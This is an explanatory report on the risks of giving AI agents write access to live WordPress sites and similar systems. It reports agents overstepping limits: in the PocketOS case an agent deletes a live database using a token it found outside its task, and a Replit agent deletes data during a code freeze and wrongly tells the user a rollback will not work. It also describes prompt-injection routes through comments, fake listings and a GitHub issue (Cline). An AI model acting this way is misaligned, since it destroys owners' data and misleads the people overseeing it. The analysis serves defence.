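# Risks from AI agents with write access to live software deployments and shared content

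## What it means to give an agent write access to a live site

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by calling tools. A tool might fetch last month's visitor numbers or change the text of a web page. To change the page, the agent needs write access, which is permission to create, change, publish or delete material, whereas read access only lets it view material.

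In 2026, several companies that run or host websites offered agents write access to live sites, meaning sites in use by real visitors and customers. An agent with this access can correct a wrong price in an online shop while the owner is busy elsewhere, but it can also introduce a wrong price that customers may see before the owner does.

WordPress is the main example here because a large share of the world's websites run on it and its developers have publicly documented how agents connect to it. The name can refer to the free software, which anyone can install on a rented server to run a "self-hosted" site, or to WordPress.com, a commercial service owned by Automattic that runs the software for its customers. What an agent may do depends a good deal on whether the site is self-hosted or on WordPress.com.

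### How WordPress builds a page

WordPress is a content management system, a program that stores a site's text and images separately from its design and combines them when someone requests a page. When a visitor opens a bakery's contact page, for example, the server starts WordPress, which reads the site's settings (such as its name, time zone and home page) and loads the plugins the owner has switched on. It then fetches the page's text from a database and fits it into a template from the theme, the set of layouts and styles that gives every page its header, footer, colours and fonts.

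A plugin adds functions that the basic software lacks, such as a contact form or a shopping cart. Make WordPress' *Abilities API* defines it as a piece of software containing a group of functions that an owner can add to a site. Plugins use PHP, the language of WordPress itself, and their code runs inside the same program as everything else on the site. Changing the wording of the contact page normally affects only that page, while changing a template, a plugin or a setting usually affects many pages at once.

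A deployment is one running copy of the software, together with its data and configuration. The live deployment, which developers also call production, is the one at the public address. Careful owners test changes on a second deployment, called a staging site, which has a copy of the database and an address that customers never visit. If a new plugin breaks the staging site, people outside the business don't see the problem.

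A draft gives much narrower protection. It is a post or page stored in the live site's database but hidden from visitors until someone publishes it. This works well for an unfinished article, but plugins have no draft state, so activating one on the live site activates it for everybody.

### One request from sentence to page

Suppose the bakery's owner connects Claude to her WordPress.com account. She logs in and approves the connection, and WordPress.com issues a token, a secret string that lets its holder act on the service with the permissions attached to it. Claude's software sends the token with every later request to the service, so she doesn't have to hand over her password. Some days later, she asks Claude to change the opening hours on the bakery's contact page to 8 to 4.

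The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling the tools a service offers. WordPress.com runs an MCP server, a program that lists the tools and answers the calls. Each tool has a plain-English description, and the model chooses a tool by comparing the descriptions with the owner's sentence. She doesn't name a tool or say which site she means.

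Scalekit's *WordPress MCP*, an undated listing by a firm that sells connectors between agents and other services, publishes WordPress.com's tool descriptions. Based on those descriptions, the agent would probably begin with a tool that lists the sites the owner can reach. That tool leaves out staging and test copies unless the agent asks for them, so by default the agent ends up on the live site.

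The next tool manages content, and the agent uses it in three stages. It asks for a list of available operations, asks what inputs one of them needs, and then executes that operation. The enterprise host WordPress VIP, also part of Automattic, has built the same sequence into its own server. The host's *WordPress MCP tools* tells agents to look up what a site offers before calling anything, because this varies from site to site.

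The agent can now either edit the single block of the page that holds the opening hours or send a new version of the entire page, and the owner will probably never hear about this choice. WordPress.com's description recommends the block-level edit for small changes and reserves the full update for new content and complete rewrites. The recommendation is practical because an agent that resends the whole page also has to reproduce the address, phone number and directions correctly, although nobody asked it to touch them.

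The agent describes the planned change and asks the owner to confirm it. Once she agrees, it sends the call, a structured message with the name of the operation, the site, the new text and the token. If the server finds that the account behind the token has the right permission, WordPress replaces the stored text in the database. Visitors who load the contact page then see the new hours, after a short delay if the server is still holding a saved copy of the old page. Because the page was already public, the change needs no separate publishing step.

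### What WordPress.com opened on 20 March 2026

WordPress.com launched its MCP server in October 2025 with read-only access, which let agents view a site's content, visitor statistics and settings. On 20 March 2026, the company added write access, announcing in *Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, and Other AI Agents Can Now Take Direct Action* (WordPress.com, 2026) that agents could draft and publish posts and pages, edit existing content and manage comments on any paid plan. Owners had to enable the feature for each site, and the company promised a clear warning whenever an edit to published content would go live immediately.

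Łukasz Nowak, writing for the trade site webhosting.today that month, counted 19 new write operations across six types of content:

- Posts and pages: an agent can draft, create, edit and publish them.
- Comments: it can approve them, reply to them or move them to the trash.
- Categories and tags, the labels that sort a site's posts: it can create, rename and rearrange them.
- Media: it can correct captions, titles and alt text, the written description of an image that screen readers speak aloud.

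An owner could turn each of the 19 on or off separately. WordPress.com saved new posts and pages as drafts by default, kept most deleted items in the trash for 30 days and recorded every change in an activity log. Before building a page, the agent read the site's colours, fonts and layouts so that the new page would match the rest.

All of these operations concern content. In March, an agent connected this way could write a misleading article or approve a hundred spam comments, but none of the 19 operations let it replace the theme or install a plugin.

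That boundary has since moved well beyond content. Scalekit's listing contains 19 tools (the match with the March figure is a coincidence, since one tool can bundle many operations), and several of them can change other parts of a site. An agent can use the site-editing tool to change templates, navigation menus and global styles, and the tool's description warns that these changes affect all visitors across the site. Other tools let an agent install, update and remove plugins, switch the theme, change site settings, alter the roles of people who work on the site, and edit a domain's DNS records, the public entries that direct browsers and email to the right servers. Anthropic's *WordPress.com*, the page where Claude users add the connection, advertises more than 60 abilities and also offers the connection to some self-hosted sites that use Jetpack, a plugin from Automattic.

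The company has similarly expanded its own agent. In October, *WordPress Agent* (Burt, 2026) announced custom themes, plugin management and a connection to the workplace chat service Slack for it. In November, WordPress.com released a version of Studio, its site-building tool, that accepts a subscription to an outside AI service and publishes to WordPress.com (Diego, 2026, *Bring your own agents to WordPress Studio*).

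The March launch covered paid plans, and in November the company opened the connection to every plan, including the free one, according to *Free WordPress MCP on WordPress.com for ChatGPT and Claude* (Peduzzi, 2026). In little more than a year, the service had gone from letting agents read some customers' sites to letting any customer connect an agent that can write to their site.

### Self-hosted sites

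On a self-hosted site, what an agent can write depends mostly on which plugins the owner chooses. WordPress 6.9 introduced the Abilities API, a central register of actions that agents and other programs can find and call. Each registered action, called an ability, has defined inputs and outputs and a permission check. A separate package, the MCP Adapter, turns abilities into MCP tools. The WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026) says that developers whose code already registers abilities are "one step away from letting an AI agent use them."

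WordPress came with three abilities of its own at that stage, webhosting.today reported, and they only return information about the site, the user and the technical environment. Any ability that writes has to come from somewhere else, and a plugin's developer must mark an ability as public before the adapter will offer it to agents.

The plugin *Agent Abilities for MCP* adds 153 abilities for agents to a WordPress site. All are off until the owner turns them on, and the agent acts as an ordinary WordPress user whom the owner picks. The web host SiteGround offers its own agent, which can update text, web addresses or metadata on dozens of pages across several sites and translate a shop's entire product catalogue.

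### Bounded operations and open-ended ones

Each operation in such a list of abilities is limited, however long the list grows. An operation that renames a category takes a category and a new name, so an agent can pick the wrong category or a bad name, but it can't use that operation to delete the customer database. Someone who reads the list can predict, at least roughly, what kinds of damage are possible.

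Other tools offer no such list. Novamira is a free plugin that lets an agent run PHP code on the server, query the database, edit files and use WP-CLI, a program for administering WordPress by typed commands. Novamira's *Full WordPress access for AI agents* tells customers, "Your AI can do anything PHP can do." The site can still check whether an agent may run code at all, but that check shows very little about whether a request will do harm or good, because that depends on the code, which the agent writes anew each time.

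Novamira isolates new PHP files so that the owner can recover from a bad one, but database changes, configuration edits and directly executed code take effect immediately on whatever site the plugin is running on. The company therefore restricts the product to development and staging sites and makes the user responsible for reviewing every action. However, its sample requests include finding an error on a shop's checkout page and putting every product with a certain tag on sale at 20 percent off, and a sale reaches shoppers only if it is applied to the live site. Some customers probably use the product on live sites despite the restriction.

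Hosting companies add a platform layer underneath the site. WordPress VIP's *WordPress MCP* describes separate tools for the two layers. One set covers a site's content and configuration, and the other covers the platform, including deployments and environment management. An administrator has to enable the site tools before an agent can use them. Both sets share one connection point, so a customer who enables both gives an agent access to the site's content and to the system that deploys new code to the server.

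An agent with write access can also work for someone other than the site's owner. Shopify, which hosts online shops, and Google have announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard built on MCP. According to webhosting.today in March 2026, an agent can use it to browse a shop's catalogue, fill a cart and complete a purchase for a shopper. Such an agent writes an order into the shop's systems but does not change the shop's pages or prices.

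### How many sites this concerns

The available figures mostly come from companies with something to sell. WordPress.com said in its March announcement that its users publish 70 million posts a month and that WordPress powers more than 40 percent of the web. Both numbers measure how widely WordPress is used, and people wrote an unknown but presumably very large share of those posts. PPC Land's *WordPress.com write capabilities let AI agents edit your live site* (2026) repeats the company's claim that thousands of users connected an AI program during the months of read-only access.

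*WordPress MCP* (Blanco, 2026) puts installations of the MCP Adapter on self-hosted sites at more than 50,000 in October. Blanco was writing for DonWeb, a company that sells WordPress hosting, but still called the adapter experimental. An installation shows only that someone added the software, so an unknown number of those sites may have no agent connected.

Nowak gave the lowest estimate of adoption in March, when he wrote that most WordPress.com customers did not know what MCP was and that most people who used agents had not connected them to a website. His estimate is more credible because it weakened his own argument that hosting companies should prepare for a wave of such connections. It also predates the free plans. None of these sources counts the edits that agents have made to live sites.

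## How one edit reaches many pages, sites and users

Even an exact count of agents' edits would be a poor measure of their effect, because edits differ widely in reach. Reach, which engineers often call the "blast radius", is the number of pages, sites or users that one change affects. An agent that corrects the opening hours on a bakery's contact page changes one page, but if someone replaces a file that a plugin company serves to its customers' sites, a million sites may load the new version the same day.

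The best measurements of how far one edit can spread come from security incidents in 2026. People caused all of these incidents, attackers in most cases and an employee running a test in one. The incidents are still relevant to agents because the software spreads a change the same way whether a person or an agent made it.

### Pages on a single site

An edit to a post has the smallest reach. The post's text is stored in one database record, and people see a change only when they visit. Anyone with the Editor role can restore the old text, which the next visitor will see. However, the headline may also appear on the home page and in category lists, and WordPress.com can email a new post to subscribers. Correcting the post on the site doesn't change the emailed copies.

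Much of what a visitor sees is stored outside that record. The footer usually comes from a template part, a piece of layout that the theme's templates share, and the colours and fonts come from global styles, which set design rules for the whole site. A page may also include a synced pattern, which is a block of content, such as a box with a phone number, that an author has placed on several pages. Each page stores only the pattern's ID, and WordPress fills in the current content when it builds the page.

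If someone edits the stored footer of a 50-page site, every page shows the new footer the next time it loads, except any pages the server still has cached. Synced patterns are the easiest to misjudge, because someone can edit one while looking at a single page. Editors can change them, whereas WordPress by default lets only Administrators change templates and global styles. Anyone who can make a change can also reverse it, but somebody has to notice it first, and an owner who asked for a correction to the contact page will probably check only that page.

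A shared object can also contain code. Every wiki that runs on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, has a page called MediaWiki:Common.js. It holds JavaScript code that runs in the browser of everyone who visits the site, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. Each user also has a personal script page whose code runs only for that user. On English Wikipedia, only fifteen people, called interface administrators, can edit the site-wide page.

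On 5 March 2026, a self-copying script, or worm, spread through these pages. An employee of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, added hundreds of other people's scripts to his own script page while testing how user scripts load, according to a comment on a ticket in the Foundation's public bug tracker (Wikimedia Phabricator, *User and site scripts are globally disabled*, 2026). One of them was a vandal's script that had been on Russian Wikipedia since March 2024, according to AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026).

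The script would have done little damage from an ordinary account, but the employee's account had extensive permissions across Wikimedia's wikis. On a second ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only*, volunteers worked out what happened next. Code from the script ended up in the site-wide page of Meta-Wiki, where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate their work, and in other users' personal script pages. Accounts with advanced permissions then began posting a message in Russian saying that the project was closing.

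The Wikimedia Foundation confirmed the outline of the incident in a statement reproduced in a forum thread, *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026). It said staff had "inadvertently activated dormant code" during a security review. The code was active for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, and the Foundation later restored them.

To stop the worm, engineers made all the Wikimedia wikis read-only. According to The Signpost, this lasted about an hour from 16:00 UTC, although one user reported being unable to edit from 15:32. The engineers also switched off site-wide and personal scripts on every wiki, then restored them later that day with some restrictions. Several volunteers thought this excessive because the worm had affected only Meta-Wiki. Another replied that the code could in theory have written to every wiki's site-wide page if it had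 been run by a steward, a volunteer with rights on every wiki. The engineers' caution seems reasonable because they had to act while still investigating.

### Many sites on one copy of a theme

WordPress can run many sites from one installation, an arrangement called multisite. Each site has its own pages and settings, but they all share one set of plugin and theme files. The network administrator can activate a plugin for every site at once, and individual site administrators can't deactivate it. When someone changes a shared file, every site that uses it runs the new version from the next page load.

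In a hypothetical example, an agency runs 200 client sites of 50 pages each on one multisite network, all using the agency's own theme. The theme's footer has a "Contact" link to /contact on whichever site the visitor is reading. One client, a dentist, has renamed that page /visit-us and wants the footer to match. An employee passes the request to an agent that can edit files on the server. The agent finds the old link in the theme's footer file, replaces it and loads the dentist's home page to check that the link works.

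The new contact link works on the intended client's site, but the agent has changed the footer of all 200 sites, so the edit reaches 200 × 50 = 10,000 pages instead of 50. The other 199 clients have no page called /visit-us, so the contact link on their 9,950 pages now leads to an error message.

A safer edit was probably available. If the theme is one of the newer ones that work with WordPress's site editor, a change made there is saved in the dentist's own database and overrides the theme file for that site alone. Clients who had already customised their footers this way would keep their own versions, so 10,000 is an upper limit. Any of the other clients might notice the broken link, but only the agency can correct the shared file.

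### Releases through an update channel

If the agency's 200 sites were instead separate installations, each with its own copy of the theme, an edit to the dentist's copy would change only the dentist's 50 pages. The mistake would reach the other clients only if the agent or an employee published the edited theme through the agency's update channel, which takes hours rather than moments to deliver a new version to the sites.

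WordPress sites request plugin updates on a timetable, rather than having WordPress.org send them out. Each site sends a list of its plugins to WordPress.org, which runs the main public directory of free plugins and themes, and gets back a list of newer versions. WordPress' *wp_schedule_update_checks()* function sets these checks to run twice a day, counting from when the site first schedules them. A site set up at 10 a.m. therefore checks at about 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., as Hardie explains in *How long does it take between when a plugin update is released*. Another site on the same server may check at 2 a.m. and 2 p.m.

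Site owners can switch on automatic updates for each plugin or theme. Once they are on, WordPress runs them twice a day by default.

If the moments at which sites check are spread evenly over the 12 hours, the share of auto-updating sites that have received a release after *t* hours is *t*/12, up to a maximum of 1. Half of them have it after six hours. For the agency's mistake, assuming that all 200 sites have automatic updates switched on and follow the default timetable, the formula gives these figures:

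| Time since release | Share of sites reached | Sites | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 3.5% | about 7 | about 350 |
| 1 hour | 8.3% | about 17 | about 830 |
| 3 hours | 25% | 50 | 2,500 |
| 6 hours | 50% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 12 hours | 100% | 200 | 10,000 |

If an agency noticed the broken link after an hour and withdrew the release, about 183 clients would avoid it. If only half of the clients had automatic updates on, all the site and page counts in the table would halve. The other clients would get the new version when somebody clicked "update".

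By default, WordPress's *wp_update_plugins()* function skips a check for new plugin versions if the last one was less than 12 hours ago. The limit falls to two hours when WordPress is running scheduled tasks, one hour when an administrator opens the Plugins screen, and one minute on the Updates screen. The function doesn't install updates, so the limits on those two screens mainly affect how soon an administrator sees that an update exists.

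The assumption that checks are evenly spread is a reasonable approximation. It would have been less accurate before 2016, when WordPress also ran a background update check at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The WordPress developer dd32 (2016) removed that check because background updates already ran after each site's own version check.

Sites with few visitors are the main exception. By default, WordPress runs its scheduled tasks only when somebody visits, and Hardie gives the example of a site that has no visitors overnight and goes 21 hours between checks. Some sites therefore probably take longer than 12 hours to update, although some hosting companies avoid this delay by starting the tasks from the server every few minutes. The curve starts only when the channel begins to offer the release, so a cooldown such as WordPress.org's moves the whole curve later.

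On 7 April 2026, an attacker who had broken into the update system of Nextend, the maker of the plugin Smart Slider 3 Pro, used it to publish a malicious version of the plugin. A user called tinpeas wrote on the WordPress.org support forum that an automatic update had broken every site where they used the plugin. Nextend replied there that the malicious version had been available for about six hours before the company shut down its update servers.

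If Nextend's customers followed the default timetable, the formula implies that about half of the sites with automatic updates switched on received the malicious version. This is only an estimate, and Nextend's notices give no count of infected sites. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* (2026) applied the circulating figure of 800,000 to Smart Slider 3 Pro, but according to *Critical Supply Chain Compromise in Smart Slider 3 Pro* (Edouard, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Patchstack, that figure counts installations of the free and paid editions together. The attacker tampered only with the paid edition, so the number of infected sites must be smaller.

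Shutting down the servers prevented further downloads but did not remove the malicious version from sites that already had it. Smart Slider's *WordPress security advisory* (2026) warns of hidden accounts and files that can restore the attacker's access, and owners of multisite networks have to check each site's scheduled tasks separately.

In another case that spring, the exposure lasted much longer than six hours. The security firm Wordfence found that an attacker had inserted a backdoor, a hidden way into a site, into one of the vendor ShapedPlugin's paid plugins on 21 May. According to Wordfence's *PSA* (2026), its researchers could still download the affected version from the vendor's official update server on 12 June. Over those three weeks, nearly every auto-updating site would have fetched the release despite the 12-hour interval, as would many owners who update by hand.

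#### A release that did nothing for eight months

A harmful release can also finish spreading long before it activates. In early 2025, a buyer paid six figures for Essential Plugin, a business with more than 30 free WordPress plugins. In Anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026), Austin Ginder, who maintains sites for clients, traced how the buyer then planted a backdoor in the plugins.

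On 8 August 2025, the new owner released a version of the plugin Countdown Timer Ultimate with a note that mentioned only a compatibility check. The release added 191 lines of code, including a backdoor through which the owner's server could run commands on any site with the plugin. On the default update schedule, most auto-updating sites would have had this code within a day. The server sent nothing harmful through the backdoor for eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026, it began sending malicious code, which the sites could run without another update.

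WordPress.org closed 31 of the company's plugins on 7 April, which stopped new downloads. The next day it forced a corrected version onto sites that already had the plugins. The correction cut the connection to the attacker's server but left the altered configuration files as they were.

Ginder compared backups of one client's site and worked out that the attack altered its configuration file between 04:22 and 11:06 UTC on 6 April. The Next Web presented those 6 hours and 44 minutes as the period in which the attacker's server sent malicious code to every affected site, but his evidence comes from only one site. Ginder also put the plugins' active installations in the hundreds of thousands. As with Smart Slider, that figure counts the sites that had the software, and nobody knows how many of them the attacker altered.

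### Scripts that sites load from a vendor's server

Some plugins keep part of their code in a script on the vendor's servers. The site's page contains only the script's address, and each visitor's browser fetches the script from there. If the vendor changes the script, browsers start running the new version without a plugin update for the site's owner to approve.

Awesome Motive, a large WordPress plugin company, delivers the marketing tools OptinMonster, TrustPulse and PushEngage this way. Their scripts come from a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers in different places that hold copies of the same files. In June 2026, an attacker broke into the server behind the OptinMonster marketing website and found a key to the company's CDN account. According to OptinMonster's *Security Incident* (2026), the attacker used that key to alter the OptinMonster and TrustPulse scripts without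 touching the servers that run the two products.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that PushEngage later confirmed an attacker had served altered copies of its script too. An agent that maintained a vendor's scripts would need a similar key, and one mistaken upload could reach just as many sites.

The altered scripts did nothing to ordinary visitors, but when a logged-in WordPress administrator loaded an affected page, the code used that person's session to create a hidden administrator account and install a backdoor plugin. The requests were almost identical to those made when an administrator adds a user. Jong (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on OptinMonster, TrustPulse, and PushEngage*, points out that even a fully updated site could receive the malicious code, because the change took place entirely on the CDN.

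Accounts of how long this lasted differ. In Jong's timeline, the OptinMonster and TrustPulse code was first seen at 22:17 UTC on 12 June and last seen at 22:42, 25 minutes later. OptinMonster put the exposure at "a few hours", based on its CDN provider's logs. The longer estimate is probably safer for owners to use, since outside researchers only know what the file contained when they checked it. Some CDN servers were still delivering the altered PushEngage script on the evening of 13 June.

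In 25 minutes, a release through the update channel would reach about 3.5 percent of auto-updating sites, as in the table above. In the same time, a changed script can reach any site that loads it and has a visitor, except where the browser or the CDN still holds an older copy.

The number of sites harmed is much less certain. Sansec, the security firm that discovered the attack, takes the headline figure in its report *OptinMonster supply chain attack hits 1.2 million sites* (2026) from the number of sites that use the three plugins. ThaiCERT's *Supply Chain Attack via CDN Affects Popular WordPress Plugins* (2026) more carefully describes those sites as "at risk". An attacker could take over a site only if a logged-in administrator loaded an affected page during the exposure.

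On 14 and 15 June, Patchstack, where Jong works, blocked 271 attempts to create administrator accounts on 13 of its customers' sites. Two of those sites accounted for nearly 200 of the attempts. Its count covers only its own customers and began after the OptinMonster and TrustPulse scripts were clean again. The number of targeted sites is therefore between 13 and 1.2 million, and the published evidence doesn't narrow that range much further.

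Site owners could remove the plugin once they heard about the attack. A firewall could block the attempts to create accounts but, as Jong acknowledges, it couldn't stop browsers from loading the script. Only the vendor and its CDN provider could restore the original files and clear the altered copies from the network.

The vendor's own detection time therefore matters. Adform, whose advertising technology many websites use, published the timings of a security incident in *Security Incident* (2026). It detected suspicious activity at 03:00 Central European Summer Time on 27 July 2026. The company later found from its logs that the malicious activity had begun more than three hours earlier, at 23:49 on 26 July.

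## How an agent comes to make a harmful change

An agent can do as much damage as an attacker with a stolen password, because its owner has already given it access. It can make a mistake while carrying out a request, or it can follow an instruction that a stranger has planted in something it reads, such as a comment or a product listing. Security researchers call planting these instructions prompt injection. The cause affects the size of the risk, because a stranger can aim for the worst outcome and reword the text if the first attempt fails, whereas nobody directs an agent's ordinary mistakes.

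### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. It ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and databases.

The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence a day later:

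1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which means that a password or key did not match the one the system expected.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token for this, so it went looking and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the same token could also delete volumes.
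4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give the service commands. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, together with the backups attached to it.

The deletion took nine seconds and required two errors. First, the agent misjudged the scope of what it was deleting, like the hypothetical agent that edited one dentist's footer and changed 200 sites. According to its later explanation, it assumed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not check whether the live system used the same volume. Second, it used a token that it happened to find and that nobody had given it for the task. Railway would have refused the request without the token, and the wrong assumption would have done no harm.

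Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main steps. It adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the API operation deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one", so a person probably made that mistake without an agent.

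Opinions differ on whether to blame the agent or the tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the blog of the database company Prisma, argues that such losses are tool failures. Abdelwahab puts more weight on the agent. He argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that it is often wrong about which environment is live. Both have a commercial interest in their answer, since Madden's company makes database tools and Abdelwahab's built the API that deleted the volume. A safer API would have made the mistake easy to reverse, but it would not have stopped the agent from trying to delete a volume to fix a mismatched key.

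Written instructions didn't stop it either. According to the agent's explanation, which Crane considers consistent with the rules he and Cursor had set, it had been instructed never to guess, and not to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the git rule, read literally, didn't cover a disk at a hosting company. Nobody can list every destructive action in advance, and a general rule like "never guess" depends on the agent recognising that it is guessing.

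### What PocketOS got back

News reports differ on the date of the deletion and on what was lost. Crane wrote that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after Railway promoted its MCP server on 23 April, so on 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would make it Saturday 25 April, the day Crane published his post. Crane's date is more reliable because he was there.

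The disagreement about the loss is mostly due to timing. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup. All newer reservations and customer sign-ups were missing, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover them. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent that Saturday helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

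Railway then recovered the data from its own backups. Leib reports that Crane announced this on the Sunday and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring everything within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates the announcement to Monday 27 April and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The 30 minutes are counted from when Cooper and Crane got in touch, so they are a poor guide to how long the rental companies went without their records.

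Some later summaries repeat the first version. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" in a summary labeled as AI-generated. The recovery is well supported, because Crane had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, and would have had strong reason to object if records were still missing. The lasting harm was therefore a disruption of more than a day for PocketOS and its customers.

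### An agent's account of its own mistake

The agent's explanation, which Crane called a confession and many readers took as one, is weaker evidence than that word suggests. When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and that answer may not match what led to the action. The request to Railway's API is better evidence because it shows what the agent did.

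A user who relies on an agent's answers may give up on data that could still be recovered. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that in July 2025 the agent on Replit, a service for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

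Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. The company then began separating the development and production databases automatically. Before that change, an agent that confused test data with live data could damage the live data directly.

### Tools that do more than the agent asked

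An agent can also choose a sensible action and still cause damage because the tool it calls does something extra. This happened on 29 November 2026 on the blog of Wbcom Designs, a company that works on clients' WordPress sites. According to *AI Agents on Client Sites* (Dubey, 2026), a publishing agent used the default settings of a company tool for featured images, the pictures that WordPress attaches to posts as a whole. By default, the tool also deleted the old featured images, and ten posts still used those images as banners in their text. The posts were ready for publication with broken pictures.

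Dubey writes that nobody had been careless. The default may suit a caller who knows that nothing else uses the old image, but the agent didn't know that the posts used it twice. Approving a plan beforehand wouldn't have helped, he adds, because a plan to "replace the featured image" doesn't mention a deletion that only the tool's developer knows about. In his experience, missing context of this kind causes most of the damage agents do.

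A bug can have the same effect as a bad default. Until version 1.4.2, released on 27 July 2026, the plugin *Agent Abilities for MCP* ignored the status that an agent requested for a new post. If an owner asked for a draft and the agent passed on the request correctly, the plugin still published the post on the live site and reported success. The agent would then presumably tell the owner that the draft was ready, and the owner would have no reason to check the public site.

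Few people can have suffered from this bug, because the plugin's listing on WordPress.org showed about ten active installations in August. The plugin's change history is more useful as a record of what can go wrong between an agent's request and its result. *Agent Abilities for MCP* lists several similar faults, all since corrected:

- The tool reversed a setting that tells search engines to leave a page out of their results, so an agent that tried to hide a page did the opposite.
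- An agent that tried to change the items in a shop order added new ones instead, which raised the customer's total.
- When an agent sent a mixture of valid and invalid product numbers, the tool added the valid products to the order and then reported that the request had failed. An agent that tried again could have added them twice.
- An agent that changed one field of a menu item erased every field it hadn't mentioned.

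Even a tool that works as designed can mislead an agent if its description is vague. Before July's release, only three of the plugin's abilities had full descriptions of their inputs. The developer wrote that agents had been guessing, for example, whether a new value would replace the existing ones or be added to them. The release added descriptions for all 505 inputs.

Outdated information causes another kind of error. Suppose the bakery's agent reads the contact page at 10:00 to change the opening hours. At 10:02, an employee corrects the phone number on the same page. At 10:05, the agent sends back the whole page with the new hours and the old phone number. Unless the tool checks whether the page has changed since 10:00, the wrong number returns to the live site, and the employee who fixed it has no reason to look again. An agent that edits only the block with the opening hours avoids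 this problem, unless the phone number is in the same block.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its owner's request and the material it reads as one sequence of text. It usually treats the request as an instruction and the rest as information, but nothing in the software guarantees this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a paper on text that spreads between agents, describes prompt injection as exploiting the fact that applications built on language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from outside content.

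On a website, comments are the most obvious way for an outsider to manipulate an agent, because the agent that moderates them may also have permission to edit pages. Suppose a stranger leaves a comment on the bakery's blog that looks like a note from the hosting company and asks for the phone number on the contact page to be changed. A human moderator would probably delete the comment, but an agent might make the change.

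WordPress's permission check doesn't help in this case because the request comes from the owner's account with the owner's token, so WordPress handles it like any other edit. Holding comments for approval doesn't help much either, since the agent has to read a comment to decide whether to approve it. The stranger's text can reach the agent without appearing on the public site.

Planted text can mislead an agent without looking like an instruction. *WARD* (2026), a paper on a guard program that inspects pages for attacks, describes a case in which a user asks an agent to find used city bikes in Berlin for under 200 euros. The attacker adds a "Smart Search" box to the page with ten invented listings in exactly the format the user requested. The guard passed the box as harmless because real shopping sites have similar features. An agent that only answers questions would give its user a false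 list, but one that copies suppliers' listings into an online shop could publish false products or prices.

### The Cline package

In February 2026, prompt injection appears to have reached a software update channel. Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. In December 2025, its team set up a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort the bug reports and questions that people post on GitHub, the site where Cline keeps its code. Cline's own account, by Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, describes the conditions that made this dangerous:

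- Anyone with a GitHub account could write text that the agent would read.
- The agent could run commands on the machine where it worked.
- That machine was not fully separated from the process that published new versions of Cline.

The agent's permissions let it read the code and write on bug reports, but not change the code. Its ability to run commands mattered more, because an agent with such an open-ended tool can affect systems that aren't on its list of permissions.

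A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. The company did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also set out to replace the tokens the weakness had exposed, but the team deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which people download Cline's command-line program, and left the exposed one active.

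On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version, which was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers without their consent, but Rizwan found no other change in the package. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline reported no theft of user data. The attacker could have used the same token to publish much more harmful code.

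LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Its headline counts each download as a separate machine, but automated systems also download packages, and one developer can download a package more than once. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. That caution is justified because Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but doesn't publish logs that show someone doing it. Prompt injection is still the most likely explanation, since he attributes the token's exposure to this weakness.

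### How often planted instructions work

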